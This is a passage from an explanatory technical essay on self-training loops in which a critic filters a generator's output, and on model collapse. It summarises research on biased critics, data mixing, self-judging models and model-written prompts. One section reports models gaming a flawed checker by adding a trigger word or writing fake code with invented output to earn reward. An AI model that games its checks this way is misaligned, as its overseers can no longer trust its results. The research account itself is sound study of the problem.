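This factor is always below 1, because cutting off both tails of a bell curve reduces its variance. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the generator's weights and the critic's after $k$ rounds. With $p$ weights, the next round gives

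$$D_{k+1}\le\rho^2 D_k+\frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $n_k$ the number of accepted examples per weight in that round. The first term is what remains of the previous distance, so the starting distance fades with every round. The second is new sampling noise, which disappears if the loop accepts more and more examples over time. The generator then ends up at $\theta_c$, wherever the truth lies.

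### Less variance, more bias

Filtering can help even a generator that does not lean in either direction, because weights estimated from a small real dataset are noisy. Yi and colleagues split the squared error after one round into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_1-\theta^*\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_1\mid\hat\theta_0)\big]}_{\text{synthetic variance}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_1\mid\hat\theta_0]\big)}_{\text{verification variance}}+\underbrace{\big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_1]-\theta^*\big\|^2}_{\text{verification bias}}$$

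Synthetic variance comes from the randomness of the new examples and shrinks as their number grows. Verification variance is the random error left over from the starting estimate, and filtering reduces it. Verification bias is the error the critic adds.

For example, suppose there is a single weight, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the critic's centre is 0.15 from the truth. The generator starts from 100 real observations, so its expected squared error is 0.0100. It then trains on 800 accepted examples. The approximation that Yi and colleagues derive gives these results for a lenient critic ($h=2$) and a strict one ($h=1$):

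| Part of the squared error | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic variance | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| Verification variance | 0.0059 | 0.0008 |
| Verification bias | 0.0012 | 0.0113 |
| **Total after one round** | **0.0081** | **0.0125** |

The lenient critic improves the generator in the first round, while the strict one makes it worse. With enough data, both eventually bring the generator's squared error to 0.0225, more than twice its starting value. Without bias, both critics would keep improving the generator.

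### Strictness and speed

When the generator reaches the critic's centre, the critic rejects equally many candidates on each side, so the average stays where it is. This is true of a wide band and a narrow one. Strictness therefore changes how fast the generator approaches the centre, but not where the centre is:

| Half-width $h$ | Candidates accepted at the centre | Factor $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
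| 2 | 95% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.08 |

On the caution scale, a stricter critic might leave 40% of the distance after each round instead of 70%. The generator would then pass zero, the correct value, during the second round and reach 0.27 by the fourth. With the more lenient critic, it would be almost exactly at zero by the fourth round.

Yi and colleagues prove that a filter with only one boundary, which has no centre, makes the generator drift without limit. A generator that starts exactly at the boundary and trains on a very large sample each round moves 0.8 standard deviations past the boundary in the first round and is about 2.1 past it after ten rounds. The steps shrink because fewer candidates fail, but the drift never stops. The medicines policy's rule about caution is a filter of this kind if the critic applies it as a minimum, because an answer can then fail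 for too little caution but never for too much.

Yi and colleagues count examples after filtering, so their analysis does not show how many candidates a stricter filter removes. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, fix the number of candidates instead. Their critic has no bias because it compares each synthetic answer with the true value. Even so, when training updates only some of the weights, as many lightweight fine-tuning methods do, tightening the filter can first reduce the error and then increase it. The frozen weights keep their errors, and a very strict filter leaves too few examples to estimate the other weights well.

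They also found that too little randomness in the candidates hurts. If the candidates barely vary, the critic mostly accepts those for questions the generator already answers correctly, so the generator learns little. With more randomness, some candidates happen to offset the generator's error, and the critic can select them. In a test on predicting how similar people would rate two sentences, the error was lowest at intermediate levels of strictness and randomness. In a language model, the sampling temperature controls the randomness.

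The two analyses roughly agree on how fast the error shrinks. For a narrow band, the factor $\rho^2$ in the theory of Yi and colleagues is about $h^4/9$. Sheen and Zhou prove that each round multiplies the squared starting error by at most $2h^4/9$ when the band is narrow enough. For a wide band, they show that the number of rounds needed to remove a fixed share of the error grows at least in proportion to $h^2$.

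### From simulations to summaries

Yi and colleagues first tested the theory in a 60-round simulation, increasing the sample from 100 to 5,500 examples. With a biased critic, the weights converged on the critic's centre, and they converged faster when the critic was stricter. With an unbiased critic, filtered training consistently beat unfiltered training. Random inputs and differently shaped acceptance regions gave similar results.

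The researchers then trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. The critic was a separate network trained to tell real digits from synthetic ones. In each round, the loop kept the 10% of images of each digit that the critic scored as most realistic and retrained the generator on them. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality deteriorated badly.

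Much of that improvement probably came from information in the critic, since the strongest critic had trained on the 60,000 real images. With critics trained on fewer images, performance plateaued early or declined. When the generator started with all 60,000, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved its FID.

The researchers also tracked a loss based on how well the generator accounted for unseen real images, and this measure showed the predicted reversal. It improved until about rounds 10 to 15, then worsened to about 111 by round 50, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round changed how fast the loss improved early on, but the final losses were similar. The critic rewarded realistic digits regardless of their variety. Meanwhile, FID continued to improve, so a builder who watched only FID would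 have missed the decline. The experiment does not match the theory exactly, because keeping the top 10% is a ranking rule, and some of the decline may be the loss of variety that ranking causes anyway.

In a language-model test, the team fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M on one-eighth of a collection of news summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the loop kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without this filtering, scores fluctuated around their starting level.

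That experiment tested a good critic rather than a biased one, because the critic compared each summary with the true reference. The final test used the same word-overlap measure as the critic, so it could not detect any harm from selecting for overlap. The results show that repeated filtering can help a language model, but not what happens when the critic's standard is wrong.

### Why other studies find a threshold

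Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found a sudden switch between success and failure instead of a gradual pull. In their theory, a generator assigns examples to one of two classes and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The critic keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a model trained on the kept labels reaches 100% accuracy if

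$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and 0% if $p$ is above $p_*$. At the threshold, half of the kept labels are wrong. A critic that keeps 90% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones has a threshold of 0.6, so it can cope with a generator that is wrong 59% of the time but not 61%.

The jump depends on having only two labels and unlimited data. The new model learns the majority label, and a large enough sample leaves no doubt which label that is. Yi and colleagues measure the distance between the estimated and true weights, which changes gradually.

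Feng and colleagues also found gradual changes in their experiments. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. With ten million synthetic examples, a critic that kept all the good answers and roughly half of the bad ones was enough for the new model to beat the generator. In a simulation with a weaker critic, training on about 10,000 examples worked better than training on more. The split into variance and bias may explain this, because more data reduces the variance but leaves the critic's bias in place.

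Their news-summary experiment shows that a better writer is not always a better critic. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to choose among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Letting Llama-2 choose among its own summaries worked better. This experiment had only one round. Yi and colleagues adapted the set-up for repeated rounds, but used only the critic with access to the references.

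Feng and colleagues' threshold also applies to a single round. Suppose 30% of the labels are correct and the generator reproduces whatever mixture it trains on. The critic that accepts 90% of correct labels and 60% of incorrect ones multiplies the odds of a correct label by 1.5 in each round. The correct share rises to 39%, then 49%, then 59%, so repeated rounds can succeed even when a single round would fail.

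Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with random critic errors. In their theory, the outcome depends only on the sign of

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

the critic's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If $J$ is positive, correct answers eventually take over and the errors only slow learning down. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers found the same boundary when they added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why $J$ matters: subtracting the group's average reward cancels the false-positive rate, and what is left of the training signal is proportional to $J$.

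### Errors a generator can learn

A generator can't learn to exploit a critic's random errors, because no habit makes them more likely, but a systematic error can reward a particular habit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with reinforcement learning against a checker with deliberate flaws, using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

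Moderate random errors in the checker only delayed learning. So did a flaw that made it reject correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every answer passed by about step 50 and the models stopped improving. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, a checker that accepts anything within a wide band centred on the truth would eventually lead the model to the truth, but only because random noise keeps putting some candidates outside the band.

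The researchers also made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with a correct checker. When it was "python", the models wrote imitation code and invented its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

The initial false-positive rate did not predict these outcomes, and collapse could occur even when the rate was very low. In one comparison, a critic that accepted wrong answers unevenly around the correct value caused collapse, while a symmetric critic with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. This is the best evidence so far that the position of the accepted band can matter more than its width when training a language model, although the task was simple arithmetic and the critics' flaws were artificial.

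A critic's naturally occurring errors can favour particular mistakes even when they are harmless on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with imperfect tests for computer programs. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any of three model families. This agrees with the theory of Rad and colleagues, which predicts no such increase when $J$ is positive. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify in advance.

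### Poor data with an exact check

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya et al., 2025) shows that a loop can succeed even when most of its outside data is wrong. The generator attempts each problem several times, and an exact check keeps the correct answers. An outside labeller then answers the problems the generator failed to solve, and needs to get only a share $\beta$ of them right. The loop adds all of the labeller's answers to the training data, including the wrong ones, and repeats.

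Once the labeller has supplied a correct answer, the generator will sometimes reproduce it, and the check can then find it and add more copies. In theory, the number of rounds needed to reduce the generator's error rate to $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\beta$. If the labeller is right 10% of the time and the target error rate is 5%, the full bound is about 58 rounds.

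Amin and colleagues tried the method for five rounds with Gemma 2 2B on grade-school mathematics:

| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% |
| The model's own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% |
| The model's own correct answers | 37.1% |
| The same, plus labeller's answers to random problems | 42.0% |
| The same, plus labeller's answers to failed problems | 44.6% |

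The labeller was the original Gemma model given extra attempts, and the researchers used the answer key to pick out any correct answers. The gain therefore came from the answer key and from concentrating effort on hard problems, rather than from a more knowledgeable teacher. On programming problems, the labeller's answers improved results on the training set but made little difference on the test set.

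This optimism is compatible with the warning from Yi and colleagues because the two theories put the errors in different places. A wrong answer from the labeller does limited damage when an exact check decides which of the generator's answers to keep. An error in the check would affect every round, and Amin and colleagues leave imperfect checks to future work. A pharmacist who could answer only a tenth of the hardest dosage questions might still greatly help the medicines model if a program could check every dosage against the leaflet. The company has no program that can check caution in this way, so it relies on a critic with its centre at 0.3.

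## Mixing in human data and data from earlier rounds

A loop can degrade even without a critic, because each generator learns from a finite sample of the previous generator's output. Rare kinds of answer drop out of the sample by chance and are then missing from every later round. Builders can slow or stop this by adding human-written data or keeping the data from earlier rounds, but both also limit how far the critic can move the generator.

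### Losing answers by chance

Suppose 1% of the generator's ibuprofen answers warn that the drug can interfere with low-dose aspirin. The company draws 100 answers at random, and the next generator learns to reproduce them in exactly those proportions. The chance that none of the 100 contains the warning is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If the sample contains no warnings, the new generator never gives the warning, so no later sample can contain it. In other loops the sample happens to contain two or three warnings and the share rises, so the average over many loops stays at 1%. The warning is gone from about 53% of loops after two rounds and about 84% after ten. Eventually, the generator never gives the warning in 99% of loops and always gives it in the other 1%.

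Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) prove in *Lost in Retraining* that a broad class of simple statistical models loses variety in the same way when each round fits the previous round's output as closely as possible. A real language model's losses are less permanent, because it rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero and might relearn the warning from related prompts.

A larger sample mainly keeps the more common answers from being lost. A training set of 20,000 texts would contain the aspirin warning about 200 times. But a kind of answer that occurs once in 20,000 texts on average would be missing from that set 37% of the time, as the warning was from the sample of 100.

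### The Nature experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Besides sampling error, they named two causes: a model may be too limited to represent the data, and training may fit the data imperfectly.

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset, and the process repeated for several generations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Later generations lost part of this improvement, but the loss was minor when the researchers kept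 a random 10% of the original data in each round.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, more of the output was text that the first model would have been very likely to produce, but more of it was also text that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalising repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

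The experiment does not isolate sampling error. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, so each round favoured common phrases. The researchers did not filter the output, and in the harsher version they discarded all the original text after the first round.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that nobody has to throw the old data away. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. Each new model trained only on the latest collection in one series, and on the original stories plus all the collections generated so far in the other. Every model started from new random weights.

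| Model | Test loss, round 1 | Round 4, data replaced | Round 4, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Lower loss is better. The low temperature did a lot of damage when new data replaced old, but almost none when the old data stayed. The amount of data explains only part of the difference. Replacing the old stories with a synthetic collection as large as the accumulated one still raised the small GPT-2 model's loss to 2.18. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was real only in the sense that it came from outside the loop.

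Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Let $\hat w_i$ be the fitted weights after round $i$, and $e_i$ the random error in that round's batch. The first $i-1$ batches together give the weights $\hat w_{i-1}$. The new batch comes from that model, so on its own it would give $\hat w_{i-1}+e_i$. Fitting all $i$ batches together gives the average:

$$\hat w_i=\frac{(i-1)\,\hat w_{i-1}+(\hat w_{i-1}+e_i)}{i}=\hat w_{i-1}+\frac{e_i}{i}$$

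Later batches pass on the error from an earlier batch without enlarging it. The squares of independent errors add, so if new data are added to the old, the total squared error is proportional to $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. If new data replace the old, each round adds its full error and the total keeps growing.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
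|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The proof assumes equal batches, no filtering, and errors that point in a new random direction each time. For a generator of face images, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses became rare.

### What counts as collapse

Part of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of rare data, and the appearance of text unlike anything in the original data. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it reported collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids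 collapse.

Shumailov's language models also meet some of the definitions but not others. In an earlier version of that work, perplexity rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's, rather than growing without limit. The later models still produced text that the original model never would have.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long total collapse takes. If each round copies the proportions in a sample of $D$ items, the expected number of rounds before only one kind is left is proportional to

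$$D\times H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. With the quantities of text that companies use for pretraining, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. The authors therefore call the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, though they do expect models to lose some rare data.

These reassuring results apply to pretraining on the web, where old human text stays available. A generator-critic loop often trains on only thousands of texts and may discard them after each round. Such a loop would still take a very long time to narrow to a single answer by chance alone, but it could lose its rarest answers in the first round.

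### How a little real data stabilises training

In 2026, several theorists studied loops that receive new real data in every round. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real text, $P_t$ the generator's distribution, and $\alpha$ the share of fresh real data in each training set. Then

$$P_{t+1}-P^*=(1-\alpha)(P_t-P^*)$$

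If each round's data replaces the last and 10% of it is real, the gap shrinks by a tenth every round. About 35% of it remains after ten rounds and almost none after a hundred. Keeping the data from every round limits random error well, but it slows the correction of an existing error because old synthetic text dilutes each new batch. If the initial pool is as large as each later batch, and 10% of each batch is fresh real data, 81% of the gap remains after ten rounds and 66% after a hundred.

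With no real data at all, Hardt's generator stays exactly where it began, because unlimited samples leave no sampling error. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, put that error back. Their simplified language model estimates the probability of each next token by counting. If every round uses $n$ samples, of which a share $\alpha$ is fresh real data on average, the squared error eventually settles at

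$$R_\infty=\frac{R_0}{1-\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2}$$

where $R_0$ is the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. For 10,000 samples per round, this gives:

| Fresh real data | Long-run squared error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times |
| 1% | 50 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times |
| 25% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times |

The first few percent of real data make by far the biggest difference. With a fixed sample size, the loop never beats its first model. It can if the samples keep growing, and with a constant share of real data the error then falls to zero. Reusing the original data does not have this effect. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that, without new information about the real distribution, no later training set allows a better estimate than the best one available from the original data. Gerstgrasser's models trained on accumulated data did improve,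 but the larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the first models may have been undertrained.

Jangjoo and colleagues (*Physical Review Letters*, 2026) claim that in some of their models, one outside data point per round prevents collapse, even when the synthetic sample is very large. One point among a million has very little influence, but a sample of a million also has very little random error, and the two stay in balance over many rounds.

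A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. In one of their examples, a model estimates an average count whose true value is 5. Adding a single outside data point each round stops the estimate from falling to zero, but it keeps fluctuating and is typically off by about 30%. A language model must also preserve far more than one number, and a single text can restore only the kinds of content it contains.

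All three analyses treat the real data as correct by definition and use no critic to filter the generated data. The synthetic text therefore adds no new information, so a developer who only wanted to imitate the real data would do better to collect real data and train only on that. A generator-critic loop is worth running only if the critic's choices add something that the real data lack.

### The pull towards what is easy to learn

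Unlike sampling error, training pushes the data in a particular direction. Researchers who study the evolution of language have seen this in iterated learning experiments, where one person learns a small invented language, uses it, and passes the result to the next learner. Each learner fills the gaps with patterns that are easy to learn. Over many steps, the language comes to reflect the learners' tendencies more than the original material. Something similar has happened to irregular verbs in English. Rarer forms tend to become regular, while "went" survives because people hear it constantly.

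Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, drew five predictions from this theory and tested them on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten rounds, they had each model write 50,000 passages from short prompts, then fine-tuned the original model on those passages. They ran every condition five times.

They predicted that rare sentence patterns would disappear first, with losses following the same curve as in human language. After ten rounds of unfiltered training, LLaMA-2's rarest quarter of patterns kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter, and the curve closely matched the human one. They also expected grammar to become more regular, and the share of regular verb forms in a set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, with similar changes in German and Turkish.

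The third prediction was that context-dependent patterns, such as rhetorical questions, would disappear before purely grammatical ones. They did, after an average of 4.2 rounds, compared with 8.7 for the grammatical patterns. The fourth prediction, that the spread of word frequencies would narrow, has weaker support. Guo and colleagues take a flatter frequency curve as a sign of narrowing, but a flatter curve can also mean that the model uses its words more equally.

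Their last prediction was that regular patterns would first make the language more systematic, and that the language would then become too poor to express distinctions. They consider this prediction decisive because ordinary accounts of collapse predict only decline. To test it, they measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by round three, then fell to 0.31 by round ten. To rule out the possibility that the early rounds were merely cleaning up messy text, they began another run with perfectly regular sentences. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, so this control is less convincing than the main result.

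Filtering affected the score only when it selected better passages. Keeping a random 70% of passages left the score at 0.33 after ten rounds, about the same as no filter. Keeping the 70% that a larger model judged best at conveying their content left it at 0.48. Even with this filter, the share of verb forms that were regular rose to 71%. A critic can therefore preserve the qualities it scores while the generator keeps drifting towards easy patterns in other respects.

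For the medicines model, the aspirin warning is rare and depends on what the patient already takes, while "ask your doctor" fits almost any question. If the same tendency applies to advice, the general phrase would become more common and the specific warning rarer, even if the critic scored both equally.

### Replacing, accumulating or mixing

Replacing all the data between rounds is the riskiest of the three approaches, though it lets the generator change fastest. Accumulating data limits random error, but by round ten the newest answers make up only a tenth of the pool. If the critic is good, the generator is then still learning from many answers worse than those it can now write.

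If the critic is biased, Gerstgrasser's guarantee no longer holds, and accumulating data slows the drift a great deal but doesn't stop it. Suppose the critic's choices push every new batch the same distance in the same direction, as might happen if it always rewards more caution. In the averaging formula, successive pushes are weighted by $\frac12$, $\frac13$, $\frac14$ and so on, and because they never cancel, their sum grows without limit. After ten rounds, counting the first on real data, the generator has moved by 1.9 pushes, compared with 9 without accumulation. After a hundred rounds, it has moved by 4.2, compared with 99.

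If each training set contains a fixed share $\alpha$ of reference data, the drift levels off at $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ pushes: nine with 10% reference data, three with 25% and one with 50%. A fixed mix is therefore the safer default for a loop meant to run for many rounds. The company can still archive the old batches in case it needs to go back to them.

### Restarting or continuing

A builder also has to choose which model to start training from in each round. STaR and ReST-EM both normally restarted from the original model, and ReST-EM scored lower on a separate coding test when it continued from the latest one.

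Restarting each round from the same undamaged model removes any change in the weights that the new training data do not teach again. Guo and colleagues did this to study damage from the data alone. Rare patterns still disappeared, because the generated text carried the losses from one round to the next.

Continuing to train the same generator is practical because it keeps skills that a small new dataset would not teach again, and because reinforcement learning normally works this way. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can then partly substitute for restarting. Jangjoo and colleagues found that a comparable restraint, a fixed prior belief about the model's parameters, prevented collapse in some of their models. It did not prevent collapse in the model that estimated an average count, where only outside data helped.

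Most of the evidence on mixing data comes from models that restarted each round, or from theories in which the starting weights don't matter. It may therefore not apply to a loop that continues from the previous round's weights. As of early 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model whose pretraining had continued from its predecessor's weights. For a loop that fine-tunes on modest datasets, restarting takes little extra compute and is the better choice unless a test shows that continuing works better.

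### How much reference data, and which

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the maximum safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, so no single percentage of human data suits every loop. Shumailov's 10% worked fairly well for a small model and unfiltered text, but the arithmetic above suggests that 10% would only weakly limit the effect of a critic's bias. A cautious builder might start with a quarter or a half human data and reduce that share only if an outside check shows that the generator is still improving.

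Both the number of reference texts and their share matter. The company needs about 300 randomly chosen texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the total, and about 3,000 for a kind that makes up 0.1%. It would be cheaper to ask pharmacists for examples of rare but important cases, such as patients on several heart medicines, than to collect enough random texts to include them. New examples are also more useful than reused ones because they can fill gaps in the original set.

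Text from the starting model costs almost nothing to produce and preserves that model's variety, but it also preserves the model's mistakes, so it cannot replace the pharmacists' answers.

### When reference data breaks the policy

In the theories above, the real data are the target, so moving towards them is always an improvement. A critic loop has a second target, the written policy, and the two may conflict. Hardt's result holds regardless of the quality of the reference texts, so a loop that mixes them in moves towards whatever they contain.

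Suppose the company uses old answers from a pharmacy helpline, and 30% of them give a dosage without a source, which breaks rule 2. If these answers make up half of every training set, at least 15% of the training texts break the rule, even if the critic rejects every violation. A generator that reproduces its training data will break the rule at the same rate. If the old answers make up only 10% of each training set, the minimum falls to 3%. More rounds cannot lower it further, because selection removes unsourced dosages only from the generated texts, and the old answers are mixed in again each round.

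Running the helpline answers through the critic too works for rule 2, where a program can check for a source. For rule 3, it would defeat the purpose of having reference data, because a critic that applies "caution" broadly would then shape both halves of the training set.

The company could instead send each rejected helpline answer to a pharmacist, who decides whether the critic was right. If the answer lacks a source, the pharmacist adds one. If the critic rejected a sound answer for leaving out irrelevant warnings, the answer stays in the training set, and the company has found an error in its critic.

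## Updating the critic and the prompts between rounds

A critic that never changes eventually becomes much less useful for training. As the generator improves, all sixteen ibuprofen answers may score 9.8 or 9.9, and their ranking depends on differences that the critic can't judge reliably. Some forms of reinforcement learning make this worse, because the trainer divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two answers, scores of 0.979 and 0.981 then push the generator as hard as scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Retraining the critic between rounds can help it tell the new answers apart. But if its new training data come from the loop, the critic may simply drift with the generator.

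### A critic that follows the generator

On the caution scale, the generator started at −1 and the critic's centre was at 0.3, with the correct value at 0. Suppose that each round moves the generator 30% of the way to the critic's centre, and that retraining on the loop's own output moves the critic 30% of the way to the generator. After three rounds they are at −0.39 and −0.31, and they eventually meet at −0.35. If the generator starts at $g_0$ and moves by a share $\mu$ each round, and the critic starts at $c_0$ and moves by a share $\lambda$, they meet at

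$$\frac{\lambda g_0+\mu c_0}{\lambda+\mu}$$

The correct value does not appear in this formula. If the critic moved by only 10% a round, the critic and the generator would meet at −0.025, which is almost right, but only by luck. In both cases the critic ends up centred on whatever the generator writes, so its pass rate looks excellent. Chance errors also last longer, because a critic that follows the generator adopts part of the error from an unlucky batch, whereas a frozen critic pulls the generator back.

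If pharmacists' verdicts also pull the critic towards zero by a fixed share each round, both models end up at zero, however weak the pull. With the critic following at 30%, a pull of 5% halves the remaining error about every 29 rounds, and a pull of 30% halves it about every six.

### One model in both roles

Yuan and colleagues wanted a critic that would improve along with the generator, so they used one model for both. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 model-written judgments, selected because they ranked answers in the same order as people had. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers then used DPO to train it on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores.

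GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the first model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time, the second model's 15.4% of the time, and the third model's 20.4% of the time. The first model had learned only from the starting data, so the increase covers two rounds of self-training.

The model also became a slightly better judge over those two rounds, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Most of the improvement came earlier, when training on 1,630 judging examples ranked by people raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

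The answers more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate. Scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests slipped. Claude 2, another company's model, also had some influence, because the team used it to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training in each round. The researchers expected the gains to level off but did not run the loop long enough to find out when.

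### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train a model's judging skill directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the same model, as a "meta-judge", compare its judgments of that answer in pairs. They then used DPO to train the model to write judgments more like the winning ones. To keep answers short, they selected the shortest answer among those with nearly the best score.

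The table compares this loop with one that had the same length control but no training in judging. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length:

| Round | No training in judging | Training in judging |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The gains had nearly stopped by round four without training in judging but continued with it, although the researchers had trained the judge in only the first two rounds.

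They stopped there because the meta-judge had developed strong biases. After one round of training, it chose the judgment with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one listed first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge was trained on these choices, and its average score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. It also began giving scores of 4.75 and 4.9, when its instructions specified whole numbers.

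There is much less evidence that the judge became more accurate. After four rounds, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of pairs of answers from the original model, compared with 56.0% for the untrained Llama model and 50% for guessing. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 mathematical proof-writing system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also checks its critic, but starts from human grades. Experts scored a set of proofs, and DeepSeek used the scores to train a verifier that grades a proof and lists its faults. A second model checks whether those faults are real, which is a more definite question than which of two judgments seems better. Because of this check, the verifier can't earn full reward by giving the right grade but inventing faults to justify it.

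Self-judging loops can also run out of useful prompts. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 model that learned from a language model's judgments reached a win rate of about 22% in round two, then fell to between 17% and 20% in round three, depending on the measure. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts every round contributed to the drop. The Meta-Rewarding team, by contrast, had drawn 5,000 prompts for each round from a pool of 20,000.

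### Letting the model write the questions

A model that writes its own prompts has an unlimited supply and can make them harder as the generator improves. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. One copy writes questions and the other, the generator, answers each question several times. If $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the prompt writer's reward is

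$$\min(s,\,1-s)-\text{penalty for repetition}$$

Before the penalty, a question scores 0.5, the maximum, when half the answers agree, and 0.1 when 90% agree. The generator then trains on questions of medium difficulty, with the most common answer treated as correct.

Huang and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on general reasoning tests rose by 3.8 points after three rounds. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that scores fell in longer runs. A four-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 42.6 to a peak of 49.1 in round three, then fell to 42.9 by round five. The larger model fell from 54.7 to 53.1, still well above its starting score of 49.2.

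One likely reason is that the reward favours questions on which the generator's answers are split, where a majority vote is least reliable. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) found that in a similar loop, the majority answer was correct for 83% of the questions in round one but only 65% in round five.

Some questions have no correct answer. In one example that Li and colleagues print from round one, the task is to find the smallest whole number whose square has twice as many divisors as the number itself. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice any whole number is even. A majority vote could still produce a wrong answer for the generator to learn.

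### Old questions in new words

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. The penalty compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the prompt writer can produce the same kinds of question in every round. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it labeled duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Its instructions counted two questions as duplicates if they used the same core method, so both percentages are probably too high, and the increase is better evidence of repetition.

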